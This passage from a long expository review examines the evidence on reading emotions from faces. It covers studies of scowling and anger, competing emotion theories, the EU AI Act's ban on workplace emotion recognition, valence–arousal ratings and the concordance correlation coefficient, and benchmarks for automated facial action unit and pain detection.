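All of these results depend on a separate measure of the emotion, and no available measure is very good. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* contrasts emotion with memory, which can be tested with questions that have right and wrong answers. Only the person knows how happy or scared they are, so researchers mostly ask them. People may misremember a feeling, lack a word for it or not have noticed it.

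Bodily measurements haven't provided an independent check on what a person feels. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no consistent pattern of changes in heartbeat, breathing or sweating for any one emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same.

Researchers sometimes assume that a situation evokes a particular emotion, which can make their argument circular. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie and then put it out of reach. The babies appeared to scowl, and the researchers interpreted this as anger, but they had no separate evidence that the babies were angry rather than confused or upset. Members of the team later concluded that such facial movements go with distress in general.

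If self-reports are inaccurate, the true link between feelings and faces could be stronger than 0.30. But to claim that a program detects feelings, a developer needs to test it against some measure of feeling, and the usual benchmarks don't contain one.

### The 35 percent figure

Writers often quote the statistic that people scowl only about 35 percent of the time when they are angry. In Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, the figure applies to people in urban cultures, counts partial scowls, and comes from unnamed "meta-analyses". Later versions tend to omit that partial scowls are counted.

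The 2019 review contains a possible source, a summary of an early version of Durán and Fernández-Dols's work with 131 effect sizes from 76 studies and 4,487 participants. The expected expression appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, and the averages for individual emotions ranged from 11 to 35 percent. The summary doesn't state which emotion averaged 35 percent, so the match with anger is uncertain.

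Other accounts of the same review give different numbers. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's summary gives roughly 25 percent for anger, and a later paper from Barrett's group gives about 30. These figures are not independent because they come from largely the same laboratory studies. A safer summary than 35 percent would be about a quarter to a third, counting partial scowls. Even that range describes people in experiments and may not hold for arguments at home or in traffic.

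### Actors with a detailed script

A short instruction such as "you have been insulted, and you are very angry about it" may encourage people to pose a stereotype. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) instead draws on two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who gave professional actors detailed scenarios. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley.

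The researchers used 604 of the photographs. A group of 839 participants rated the written scenarios for 13 emotions without seeing the faces, and three experts coded the actors' facial movements. For each photograph, the researchers then calculated how well the movements matched the expected expression:

match = 2 × number of shared action units / total number of action units in both

Suppose the expected angry face has AU4, AU5, AU7 and AU23, and an actor shows AU4, AU7 and AU25. The two lists have seven entries in total. AU4 and AU7 appear in both, so they account for four of the seven, and the match is 4/7, or 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement.

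The median match was 0.50 for happiness and 0.44 for both fear and surprise. Awe reached 0.63, but from only two scenarios. The other nine emotions scored below 0.40. Le Mau and colleagues graded these scores with the thresholds for reliability, which is questionable because a match of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40 percent of actors made the expected face. Their result for anger is easier to interpret. The actors scowled in about 30 percent of the anger scenarios, and about half of all scowls occurred in scenarios with a different emotional meaning.

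Le Mau and colleagues call this second figure "moderate specificity", but it is closer to what the earlier section on scores called precision. Anger scenarios made up 128 of the 604, or 21 percent. If actors scowled in 30 percent of those, they produced about 38 scowls there and must have produced a similar number in the other 476 scenarios. By this rough calculation, the actors scowled in only about 8 percent of scenarios without anger, so specificity in the usual sense was about 92 percent. A scowl was a useful clue, since it raised the probability of anger from 21 to about 50 percent, but a program that reported every scowl as anger would be wrong about half the time.

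The study is limited as evidence about feelings because the actors were portraying emotions for a photographer, who may have preferred unusual faces for the books, and because still photographs can't show movement. But it does show that skilled performers, whose work depends on being convincing, often don't make the standard expression when they have a specific situation in mind.

### Two explanations for the variation

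Supporters of basic emotion theory don't expect every angry person to scowl, because display rules and self-control can alter or hide the typical expression. In the theory of constructed emotion, this variation is part of the emotion itself, and no single face is the real expression of anger. An angry person trying to overcome an obstacle might scowl at a subordinate, smile at a customer or stay expressionless in front of a judge.

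Both theories therefore predict that people will often not scowl when angry, so a low average rate of scowling doesn't favor either one. They differ on whether the variation is scattered around one typical face or follows a pattern set by the context. Most experiments can't settle this because, as Barrett and colleagues note, researchers usually compare the expected expression with chance and seldom test a specific prediction about context. The theory of constructed emotion also needs such predictions, because if any face can express anger, no observed face could count against the theory unless it predicts which face will occur in which situation.

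The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* describes each side as arguing against an extreme position. In its account, Barrett opposes the idea that everyday emotion words perfectly match innate programs, and Ekman opposes the idea that expressions are entirely social convention. Many positions lie between these extremes, but attempts to combine the two theories have met resistance. Van Heijst and colleagues proposed that one theory explains emotions and the other explains feelings, and Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling*.

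Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What's Real?*, think more data alone won't end the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what an emotion category is. One side treats "anger" as a natural type whose instances are strongly similar, and the other treats it as an everyday word for instances that may have little in common. When an experiment on anger finds no scowl, the first side may consider the experiment flawed, while the second may consider the result a discovery.

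### Why machine learning has not settled the dispute

Some scientists hoped that computers would be neutral judges. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) describes a 2005 program that rated the Mona Lisa as 83 percent happy, 9 percent disgusted, 6 percent fearful and 2 percent angry. These precise-looking figures cannot be checked, because there is no record of the sitter's feelings.

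A 2026 article by Barrett and several colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* examined machine-learning studies from both camps. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the article, they found that the models reproduced the assumptions and examples their builders had put into them, so the results could not settle the debate.

Under the seven-class protocol, a network can only return the seven names it was trained on, however varied the faces are. Its high score shows that annotators use those names predictably, which is consistent with both theories.

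Constructionist researchers make choices that can favour their view too. Le Mau and colleagues also grouped the 604 scenarios by their emotional ratings, trying every number of groups from 1 to 604 and keeping the solution in which the faces within a group matched best. That solution had 80 groups. The median match was at least 0.40 in 34 of them, and only one of those clearly resembled a single basic emotion, fear. But ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs, and with so few faces, some groups will look consistent by chance. Allowing 80 groups is likely to produce more variety than limiting the number to 13.

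InternetUA reports that Barrett and her co-authors recommend testing the same varied data under different theories and including voice, words and context. The comparison would be fairer if researchers chose the test in advance, such as how well each model predicts what new people report feeling. They could then compare the scores without having to agree on what anger is.

InternetUA also describes a court case in which a person, not a program, interpreted someone's expression. Texas sentenced Melissa Lucio to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze indicated guilt. Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a facial expression, and this conclusion helped stop her execution in 2022. In 2026 an appeals court refused to overturn the verdict.

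### How much better could the inference be?

Laboratory studies may understate the link between feelings and faces. A short film clip often evokes only a mild feeling, and a participant sitting alone has little reason to show it. If everyone in a study is mildly amused, amusement also varies too little to produce a high correlation. This is a reasonable objection to treating a correlation of 0.30 as a general limit.

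The existing evidence gives little support to the idea that intense emotions produce the expected expressions more reliably. Most of the judo winners did not make the expected smile, even though they had just been through an intense event. Le Mau and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 444 most intense scenarios, and the average match was 0.30, compared with 0.32 for all scenarios. That result is only indirect evidence, because the actors didn't necessarily feel the emotions. A better test would use recordings of strong emotions in daily life, with reports from the people recorded.

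A correct label is weak but real evidence of what a person feels. In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) accept Durán and Fernández-Dols's numbers but call the association between emotions and predicted facial signals substantial. The association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 percent of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology.

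They have a good case against the claim that faces and feelings are unrelated. But an effect can be large by psychology's standards and still be too small for judging one person. In the office example, a scowl is three times as common when the worker is angry, so seeing one raises the probability of anger from 5 to 14 percent. A researcher comparing thousands of people could learn a lot from that difference, but a manager who took each scowl to mean anger would be wrong six times out of seven.

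Several weak clues together can give stronger evidence than one. Suppose the office worker also raises their voice, which is five times as common in angry moments as in others. If the voice and the scowl are independent once we know whether the worker is angry, the probability of anger rises from 14 to 44 percent. In practice, the clues often share a cause. A worker may both shout and scowl because a machine is noisy, and the second clue then adds much less.

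People rely on context as well. Le Mau and colleagues had one group rate the actors' faces alone and another rate each face together with its scenario. Ratings of the combination had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. The face was the weaker predictor for every emotion except anger. This shows that context changes what observers perceive, but it doesn't prove that context makes them better at identifying a feeling, because the actors may have felt nothing.

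Knowing the individual could help more. If one worker scowls in 60 percent of angry moments and only 2 percent of others, a scowl means anger 61 percent of the time at the original base rate. Barrett conceded in the Financial Times (2017) that a robot could probably learn one person's facial movements in context over a long time, but she thought generalising across all people and cultures would be far more difficult. A system that learned one person's face would need someone to collect repeated reports of what that person felt. It would also be much more intrusive than a program that labels a photograph.

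### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act prohibits the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Its preamble cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It then lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the three shortcomings Barrett and colleagues named in 2019, in the same order. The preamble's second reason is the power employers and schools have over the people they would monitor, which better science wouldn't change.

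The Act makes an exception for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 interpret this exception narrowly, excluding general monitoring of stress or burnout at work. The Act also covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't apply to software that judges the mood of a written message. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the Act, so it allows systems that detect a tired pilot or lorry driver.

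The legal definition distinguishes expressions from feelings. A program that detects a smile or a frown is not an emotion recognition system unless someone uses the result to infer an emotion. Software that reports an employee's lowered brows could therefore be lawful, but it would not be if it inferred anger from them. Changing the label on the screen wouldn't make the software lawful if the employer still used the result to judge how the employee felt.

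The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has applied since 2 February 2025, and the provisions on fines since August of that year. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

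## Rating faces on continuous scales

Ratings of valence and arousal describe how a face looks to an annotator, so they are no more direct a measure of the person's feelings than an emotion label is. However, they record degree and can be applied to almost any face. AffectNet's annotators could rate even the 35,322 faces they had labelled "none" because none of the listed emotions fitted.

### How annotators produce the numbers

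Most rating tools use the circumplex, a circle that the psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980. Valence runs from left to right, arousal runs from bottom to top, and neutral faces belong near the centre. AffectNet's software displayed the two values when an annotator clicked on a point. Each point must fall within the circle, so the squares of the two values can't add up to more than 1. For example, a face rated +0.8 for valence can have an arousal of at most +0.6.

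Mollahosseini and colleagues told the annotators that valence refers to how positive or negative "an event" is. That wording may have led some of them to imagine what had happened to the person. The ratings also aren't independent of the labels, because the software warned annotators when the two conflicted.

To rate a video, an annotator moves a joystick or mouse wheel while watching, and the software records a value for every frame. Three people used a joystick to rate the videos in Aff-Wild, the collection that grew into Aff-Wild2. Four experts rated the videos for the 10th ABAW competition, according to Kollias and colleagues.

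### The concordance correlation coefficient

Researchers usually compare predicted ratings with human ones using the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two series, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. The CCC is 1 for identical series and 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a program's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2. The two correlate at 0.9, but the predictions are 0.1 too high on average. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.144, and the bottom is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.21, so the CCC is about 0.69. Most of the drop from 0.9 comes from the narrower spread of the predictions, since the CCC would be only 0.72 even without the offset. Kollias and colleagues print an equivalent formula but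 call the two standard deviations "variances", and entering the actual variances, 0.16 and 0.04, would give 0.31.

The formula can also be written as

CCC = 1 − (mean squared error) / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]

This version shows that errors of the same size give a lower CCC on a set of faces whose ratings vary less.

### Training a model to predict ratings

A network that predicts ratings has two outputs, one for valence and one for arousal, and no softmax. The simplest loss is the mean squared error, but it favours predictions near the average. If the predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.7, the squared error is lowest when they vary only 0.7 times as much as the ratings, which gives a CCC of 0.66. Stretching the predictions to the full range would raise the CCC to 0.70 but also raise the squared error by about 18 percent. Many developers therefore train on a loss that falls as the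 CCC rises, sometimes mixed with another measure of error.

*Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (Ryumina, Axyonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts valence and arousal from faces in video. A network pretrained on ten emotion datasets turns each cropped face into 256 numbers, and a transformer then predicts the two ratings, processing 400 frames at a time. If the software finds no face in a frame, it uses the nearest frame that has one. Some videos show several people, and the team removed the wrong faces by hand, so the process wasn't fully automatic.

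### What two numbers leave out

Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so a terrified face and a furious one might both get −0.6 for valence and +0.7 for arousal. Nobody could tell the two faces apart from those numbers alone. Annotators looking at the faces can usually tell fear from anger. When one AffectNet annotator chose fear, the other chose anger 7.2 percent of the time, and when one chose anger, the other chose fear 2.9 percent of the time.

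A third scale, dominance, could separate anger from fear. It describes how much in control a person seems, which is typically a lot in anger and very little in fear. EMOTIC, a collection of photographs of whole people in their surroundings, has ratings on all three scales. In *CAGE* (2024), Wagner, Mätzler and colleagues trained a network on EMOTIC and got a CCC of 0.59 for arousal but only 0.32 for valence and 0.30 for dominance. Predictions that weak would often fail to separate the two emotions.

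Continuous scales can also obscure compound expressions. If a face looks both happy and sad, the pleasant and unpleasant parts may cancel out, leaving a valence near zero, like that of a neutral face.

### Scores on video

Ryumina and colleagues won the valence and arousal track of the 10th ABAW competition with an average CCC of 0.62. The runner-up scored 0.58 and the organisers' baseline scored 0.20. The Speech and Multimodal Interfaces Laboratory's account of its win, *First place in the 10th ABAW Competition at CVPR 2026*, gives 0.622 on the secret test videos and 0.658 on the development videos. The best average in the first competition, in 2020, was 0.447 on an earlier version of the dataset, according to *Analysing Affective Behavior in the First ABAW 2020 Competition*.

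The winners' face model accounted for most of their score, reaching 0.54 by itself. Adding the voice raised that to 0.58. The full system also used a vision-language model, which they prompted to consider posture, gestures and the surrounding scene as well as the face.

In their entry for the 11th competition, Bakin and Savchenko found that nearly all of the improvement in valence and arousal predictions came from smoothing them over time.

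Kollias and colleagues don't report how closely the four experts agreed, so it's unclear how far 0.62 is from what a person would score.

### Models and people on AffectNet

AffectNet allows a comparison with human raters because two people rated 36,000 of its images. The table gives root mean square errors on scales from −1 to +1.

| Comparison | Valence CCC | Arousal CCC | Valence error | Arousal error |
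|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 0.821 | 0.551 | 0.340 | 0.362 |
| Two annotators who chose the same emotion word | 0.951 | 0.746 | 0.190 | 0.261 |
| CAGE network (2024) | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.331 | 0.305 |
| Best result in the survey (2024) | 0.729 | 0.643 | – | – |

The last row comes from Georgiou and colleagues. The models have a lower CCC than a second annotator on valence and a higher one on arousal. The CAGE network's error is about the same as a second annotator's on valence and lower on arousal.

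The two measures give different results for valence because the spread of the numbers differs. In the second version of the formula, the denominator was about 0.65 for the two annotators and 0.39 for the network and its test labels. The human figures come from a random sample of images, while the models' figures come from the balanced validation set. The network's predictions may also have varied too little. Since the images differ, the safest conclusion is that current models are roughly as close to an annotator's rating as another annotator would be.

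Programs could still get closer to the human ratings. If each rating is the average opinion of the face plus a personal deviation, and different annotators' deviations are independent, then the difference between two annotators has twice the variance of the difference between one annotator and the average. A program that always predicted the average opinion would therefore have about 71 percent of the error between two annotators, or 0.24 for valence and 0.26 for arousal. The CAGE network's errors are well above both values.

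### Whether ratings improve the labels

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether learning the ratings helps a network choose the right emotion word. They trained two networks on AffectNet's labels alone and then on the labels and ratings together. The better network's F1 score rose from 0.599 to 0.621 with eight classes and from 0.638 to 0.664 with seven. The other network's score rose by 0.008 with eight classes and 0.015 with seven.

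All four changes were improvements, though the smallest could easily be due to chance on a test of about 4,000 images. A large gain was unlikely because an annotator who had chosen "happy" was already expected to give a positive valence, so the ratings mainly add information about how strong the expression looks.

### Rating forty emotions at once

Annotators can rate the intensity of many separate emotions instead of using two broad scales. This distinguishes fear from anger and lets one face score highly on several emotions. In *EMONET-FACE* (2025), Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues used 40 categories drawn from a handbook of emotion research. These include pride, jealousy and relief, as well as states such as fatigue and intoxication. The researchers used image generators to produce faces from written prompts, which let them balance age, gender and ethnicity. Four people with psychology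 degrees then rated each of 2,500 faces from 0 to 7 on all 40 categories.

The raters agreed only a little. Their average weighted kappa, which counts large differences more than small ones, was 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.58 for elation, 0.56 for amusement and 0.46 for anger, but slightly below zero for interest, concentration and contemplation. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous faces rather than careless raters. Differences in how raters use the scale could also contribute, since a rater who seldom goes above 3 will disagree with one who often uses 7 even if they rank the faces identically.

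The team's own model agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another (the difference of 0.019 was not statistically significant), but that is a low standard. The faces are also artificial, and a generator prompted for "triumph" probably produces a conventional image of it.

Schuhmann and colleagues report 75.7 percent accuracy for the model on 31,002 AffectNet images. This result isn't directly comparable to the usual 70 percent, because they counted an emotion as present whenever any of its related categories passed a low threshold. One face could therefore count as showing several emotions, while a program in the standard test has to pick one.

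### Emotional mimicry

In the ABAW mimicry track, programs predict the intensity of six emotions: admiration, amusement, determination, empathic pain, excitement and joy. The data come from 557 people who sat in front of their webcams and imitated the faces and voices in short videos. The organisers, Kollias and colleagues, write that the participants then rated their own mimicry from 0 to 100. The winning team, Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026), write in *Anchoring Emotions in Text* that professional annotators gave the ratings. If the organisers are right, the programs have to predict people's opinions of their own performance, which no observer could know directly from their faces.

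The winners reached an average correlation of 0.708 on the test clips, using the face, the voice and a transcript of what people said. The organisers' baselines show how little the face contributed:

| Input | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Face only (baseline) | 0.13 |
| Voice only (baseline) | 0.27 |
| Face and voice (baseline) | 0.29 |
| Face, voice and text (winner) | 0.708 |

A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the ratings, and 0.708 accounts for about half. The third-placed team, Dissanayake, Silva and colleagues (2026), found the same order on the validation clips in *Two-Stage Multimodal Framework for Emotion Mimicry Intensity Prediction*. Their best models scored 0.15 with the face, 0.37 with the voice and 0.41 with the transcript. People who imitated the same video may have repeated the same words, so the transcript could help a program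 identify the video.

Predictions from the face might improve with other networks, since Dissanayake and colleagues raised the score from 0.11 to 0.15 by changing the image features and how they combined frames. Most of the ratings are zero, including 90 percent of those for empathic pain in the training clips, which leaves few examples of a visible response. This track uses ordinary correlation, which ignores errors of scale and offset, so the score of 0.708 isn't comparable to the CCC of 0.62 for valence and arousal.

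### Are the ratings quantitative?

Averaging treats the ratings as an interval scale, which can change the result of a comparison. Suppose one annotator gives two photographs of Anna valences of 0.2 and 0.8, and gives two photographs of Ben 0.48 each. Anna's average is 0.50 and Ben's is 0.48, so Anna looks slightly more pleasant overall. A second annotator ranks the four photographs in the same order but uses higher numbers for faint smiles, so that each value is the square root of the first annotator's. Anna's average is now 0.67 and Ben's is 0.69, so Ben looks slightly more pleasant overall.

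Annotators sometimes disagree even about which side of zero a rating should fall on. AffectNet's annotators agreed on whether valence was positive or negative for about 82 percent of the images, and on whether arousal was positive or negative for only 67 percent.

Ratings of video also lag behind the face, because people take time to react. If a face's agitation rises and falls smoothly every ten seconds, and an annotator follows it perfectly but two seconds late, the correlation between the face and the rating is only 0.31. With a 30-second cycle, it would be 0.91. Researchers can shift the ratings back in time, but the delay may differ between annotators and from one moment to the next, so a file with a value for every frame is less precise than it looks.

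Despite these problems, the ratings have some use because they record whether a face looks more or less pleasant, often quite consistently. The evidence that they form an interval scale is much weaker.

### Ranking faces instead

Georgios Yannakakis, Roddy Cowie and Carlos Busso went further in *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions* (2017) and a longer version the next year, arguing that researchers should collect and use emotion ratings as rankings. *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (2019) summarises their conclusion that such labels are more valid and reliable and lead to better models. An annotator only has to decide which of two clips looks more positive, so annotators don't need to share a zero point or step size. The two annotators who disagreed about Anna and Ben would have given identical rankings.

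A program can learn directly from these comparisons. RankNet, one of the standard methods, gives each clip a score s and treats

1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

as the probability that the first clip ranks higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. Researchers can also convert existing ratings into rankings, which removes differences in how annotators use the scale but not their reaction delays.

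A ranking shows which faces express more of an emotion, but not how much any of them expresses. Even if every face in a collection is miserable, one still ranks first. A system for detecting distress therefore needs a threshold, which comparisons alone can't provide. *A Novel Markovian Framework for Integrating Absolute and Relative Ordinal Emotion Information* (2021) combines absolute labels with comparisons. A coarse grade such as low, medium or high can give the level, and comparisons can give the finer order. Comparisons also take a lot of work. AffectNet's 450,000 annotated images form about 100 billion pairs, and even an efficient sorting method would need several million judgements.

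Rankings don't remove disagreement either. Pinitas (2026), in *The Ordinal Annotation Game*, analysed data from 20 people who used a mouse wheel to follow changes in the intensity of a colour or the pitch of a sound. Five of them also followed how engaging they found clips of shooting games. Pinitas reduced every recording to "up", "down" or "no change". People who made more changes agreed more with the majority on colour and sound, but less on engagement.

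Part of the second result is simple arithmetic, because anyone who moves the wheel while most people hold still is disagreeing with the majority. Pinitas answers that the same arithmetic applied to the colours and sounds. But only five people rated engagement, and none of the clips tested judgements of faces. Judging how pleasant a face looks is probably less abstract than judging how engaging a game is, so the effect could be smaller for faces.

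### Predicting how much raters differ

A program can also predict the disagreement along with the average. Pinitas and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, trained small networks to output the mean μ and standard deviation σ of several people's ratings for each three-second stretch of video. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these two numbers determine a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that shows how common each rating should be:

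φ = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, α = μφ, β = (1 − μ)φ

If the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, then φ is 5, α is 3 and β is 2. The curve has a single peak slightly towards the high end. One can use it to calculate, for example, the share of raters who would put the face below the midpoint.

On SEWA, a set of recordings of people watching and discussing advertisements, the networks predicted the mean from visual features with a CCC of 0.75 to 0.80 and the standard deviation with a CCC of 0.51 to 0.61. On RECOLA, which shows people solving a problem together by video call, both CCCs were close to zero. The small networks, or the averaging of features over three seconds, may have lost the useful information. The faces in RECOLA may not be the cause, because Mollahosseini and colleagues list a 2015 system that reached correlations of 0.62 for valence and 0.75 for arousal on RECOLA, though it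 also used sound and bodily signals.

SEWA's ratings also come from only three annotators, and a standard deviation based on three numbers is very rough. It can also reflect differences in how annotators use the scale, not just disagreement about what they see. Suppose two annotators perceive every smile the same way, but one always gives ratings twice as high as the other's. They rate a faint smile 0.1 and 0.2 and a broad one 0.4 and 0.8. The gap is four times as wide for the broad smile, so a network that learned to predict the gap would be measuring the strength of the smile.

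## Measuring facial movement

Trained coders can record whether the lip corners rose, and how far, which a valence rating of +0.6 doesn't show. They list which parts of a face have moved and grade each movement by eye. Software can imitate the coders, or it can estimate in millimetres how far points on the face have moved.

### The Facial Action Coding System

When a facial muscle contracts, it pulls the skin towards the point where the muscle attaches to the bone, and the skin wrinkles or bulges. Ekman and Friesen's Facial Action Coding System (FACS) divides these visible changes into 44 action units (AUs), each produced by one muscle or a few that work together. For example, the zygomatic major pulls up the lip corners (AU12), and the corrugator lowers the brows (AU4). A coder who sees a broad smile with raised cheeks writes "AU6 + AU12" and doesn't have to decide whether the person is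 happy.

The coder also judges by eye how distinct each change in the face looks, and grades it 1 (trace), 2 (slight), 3 (marked), 4 (severe) or 5 (maximum). The manual uses the letters A to E for the same grades.

Candidates train for about 100 hours and must reach 70 percent agreement with expert coding to pass the certification test. Ekman estimated that one minute of video takes an hour to code, but it can take up to two, according to *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader* (Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss, 2019). That study used 640 still pictures of 80 volunteers, at 10 to 15 minutes per picture, or roughly 133 hours in total (the paper prints 13.3, apparently a misplaced decimal point).

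Two certified coders shared the work, and both coded 50 of the pictures as a check. Their agreement index was 0.83. In its usual form, this index compares the two coders' lists of units, using the formula that Le Mau and colleagues used for actors' faces. It ignores the grades, so two coders can score perfect agreement even if they differ about how strong the movements were.

The coders could also look at each volunteer's neutral face and at the video before and after the still. This helps a great deal, because some people have low brows or upturned mouths at rest. The coders of RAF-AU's web photographs had neither a neutral face nor video for comparison.

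### A pain score made of grades

Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon proposed a score for facial signs of pain that adds up FACS grades:

pain = AU4 + (the larger of AU6 and AU7) + (the larger of AU9 and AU10) + AU43

AU4 is the lowered brow, AU6 the raised cheeks, AU7 the tightened eyelids, AU9 the wrinkled nose and AU10 the raised upper lip. AU43, closed eyes, counts as 0 or 1, so the score runs from 0 to 16. Raising the cheeks and tightening the eyelids both narrow the eyes, so only the larger of the two grades is used, to avoid counting much the same change twice.

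If a patient lifts an injured arm and a coder records AU4 at 2, AU6 at 3, AU7 at 4, AU9 at 1, AU10 at 2 and closed eyes, the score is 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 9. A patient with open eyes, a brow lowered to the maximum and cheeks raised to grade 4 also gets 9, although the two faces look quite different.

The grades are only ordinal, but the sum treats every step between them as equal. Suppose grades 1 to 5 correspond to 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 6 millimetres of skin movement (invented figures). A face with only a lowered brow (AU4) at grade 4 scores 4 and has moved 4 millimetres. A face with AU4 at 2, AU7 at 2 and AU9 at 1 scores 5, but its movements add up to only 2.5 millimetres. Which face moved more depends on the spacing between grades, which can't be inferred from the grades alone.

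Even if the distances were exact, adding a millimetre of brow movement to a millimetre of nose movement would make sense as a pain score only if both were equally good signs of pain.

The score can still be a useful index if it rises when patients report more pain. But a score of 8 doesn't mean twice as much pain or movement as a score of 4.

### Detecting action units automatically

A detection program detects whether each action unit is present in a picture. Researchers calculate an F1 score for each unit, average the scores and often multiply the result by 100. The survey by Georgiou and colleagues gives scores of 64.7 on BP4D and 63.1 on DISFA, which are laboratory collections of spontaneous expressions from 41 and 27 people respectively.

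Newer programs do considerably better. *DIME* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.2 on BP4D and 74.7 on DISFA. It starts from a weakness of masked-autoencoder pre-training. Face pictures differ mostly in identity, head pose and lighting, so a network can fill in the hidden patches well while ignoring a slightly raised lip corner.

One method gives the network two photographs of the same person, with half of each hidden. The network reconstructs each photograph from its visible half, and the software subtracts one reconstruction from the other. Features the photographs share, such as the shape of the nose, cancel out. During training, the software compares the pattern of this difference with the pattern of the true difference between the photographs. It ignores the size of the difference, so a faint change counts as much as a strong one.

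When Yu and colleagues increased the number of pre-training images from 6 million to 20 million, the BP4D score of their mid-sized network rose from 66.1 to 72.0. An ordinary masked autoencoder trained on the same images improved only from 64.5 to about 65. Some movements remain hard to detect. Their largest network scored 88.6 on BP4D for raised lip corners (AU12), but only 62.3 for raised outer brows (AU2) and 63.0 for tightened lips (AU23).

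Scores are lower on everyday video. Kollias and colleagues report that in the 2026 ABAW competition, the winning team reached an average F1 of 0.51 for 12 action units, the runner-up 0.49 and the baseline 0.365. Some units are much more common than others, with parted lips appearing in about 1.6 million of the labelled frames and pressed lips in about 61,500. The organisers produced the labels partly with software, so a program's score may depend on how closely its labelling resembles that software's. The winners also used the soundtrack, which presumably helps with the mouth movements of speech.

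### How much a score depends on who is in the test

In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested how much an F1 score depends on which people are in the training and test groups. They randomly divided the 140 people in BP4D+, a larger relative of BP4D, into three groups, and did this in four different ways. With the same network and settings each time, the F1 for pressed lips (AU24) ranged from 0.10 to 0.32. One reason is that the share of frames with pressed lips varied from 2.6 to 5.5 percent between groups.

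The 95 percent margin of error, averaged over the 12 units, was ±0.065. Seventeen methods published between 2021 and 2026 scored from 0.627 to 0.668 on the same collection, a range of only 0.041, and Hinduja and colleagues conclude that much of the methods' ranking is unreliable.

The ±0.065 margin probably overstates the uncertainty in a published score, because it describes one action unit in one test group, while a published score averages 12 units over three groups. If the groups' errors were independent, averaging over the three groups would reduce the margin to about ±0.04, and averaging over the units would reduce it further. Papers that divide the people in the same way also avoid this source of noise when they compare methods. Still, many of the claimed improvements are around 0.01, which is small enough to doubt. The 0.71 that Yu and colleagues report on BP4D+ is a more convincing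 advance.

Hinduja and colleagues then trained a network on four collections and tested it on a fifth. The F1 for raised lip corners was 0.88 on BP4D+ and 0.76 on DISFA, but 0.49 on the UNBC archive, which contains videos of people with shoulder pain. Four of the units in the pain score did worse on that archive:

| Action unit | Share of frames in the pain archive | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AU4, lowered brow | 2.2% | 0.10 |
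| AU6, raised cheeks | 11.5% | 0.42 |
| AU7, tightened eyelids | 7.0% | 0.22 |
| AU10, raised upper lip | 1.1% | 0.04 |

A pain score calculated from these detections would be close to useless, but the network's output still contained some relevant information. For raised cheeks, its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.84, which means that it gives a random frame with the movement a higher value than a random frame without it 84 percent of the time. Most of the problem is the fixed threshold for "present", which suited the training collections but not the patients. A hospital could choose a new threshold, but it would need some expertly coded videos of its own patients.

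Programs can also learn to recognize pain without first detecting action units. The models in *OpenAHBU* classify four-second clips as "pain" or "no pain", and their best accuracy was 76.4 percent on one collection and 59.8 percent on another. These figures don't measure how well a program could rate the severity of pain.

### Estimating the grades

DISFA is the usual test for intensity. Its 27 participants watched videos meant to provoke natural reactions, and coders graded 12 action units from 0 to 5 in each of about 4,844 frames per person, as *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment* (2025) describes. Researchers compare a program's grades with the coders' by means of an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The version in most of these papers is

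ICC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two series and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. This is the CCC without the penalty for a difference in averages. A program that graded every movement one step too high could still score a perfect 1.

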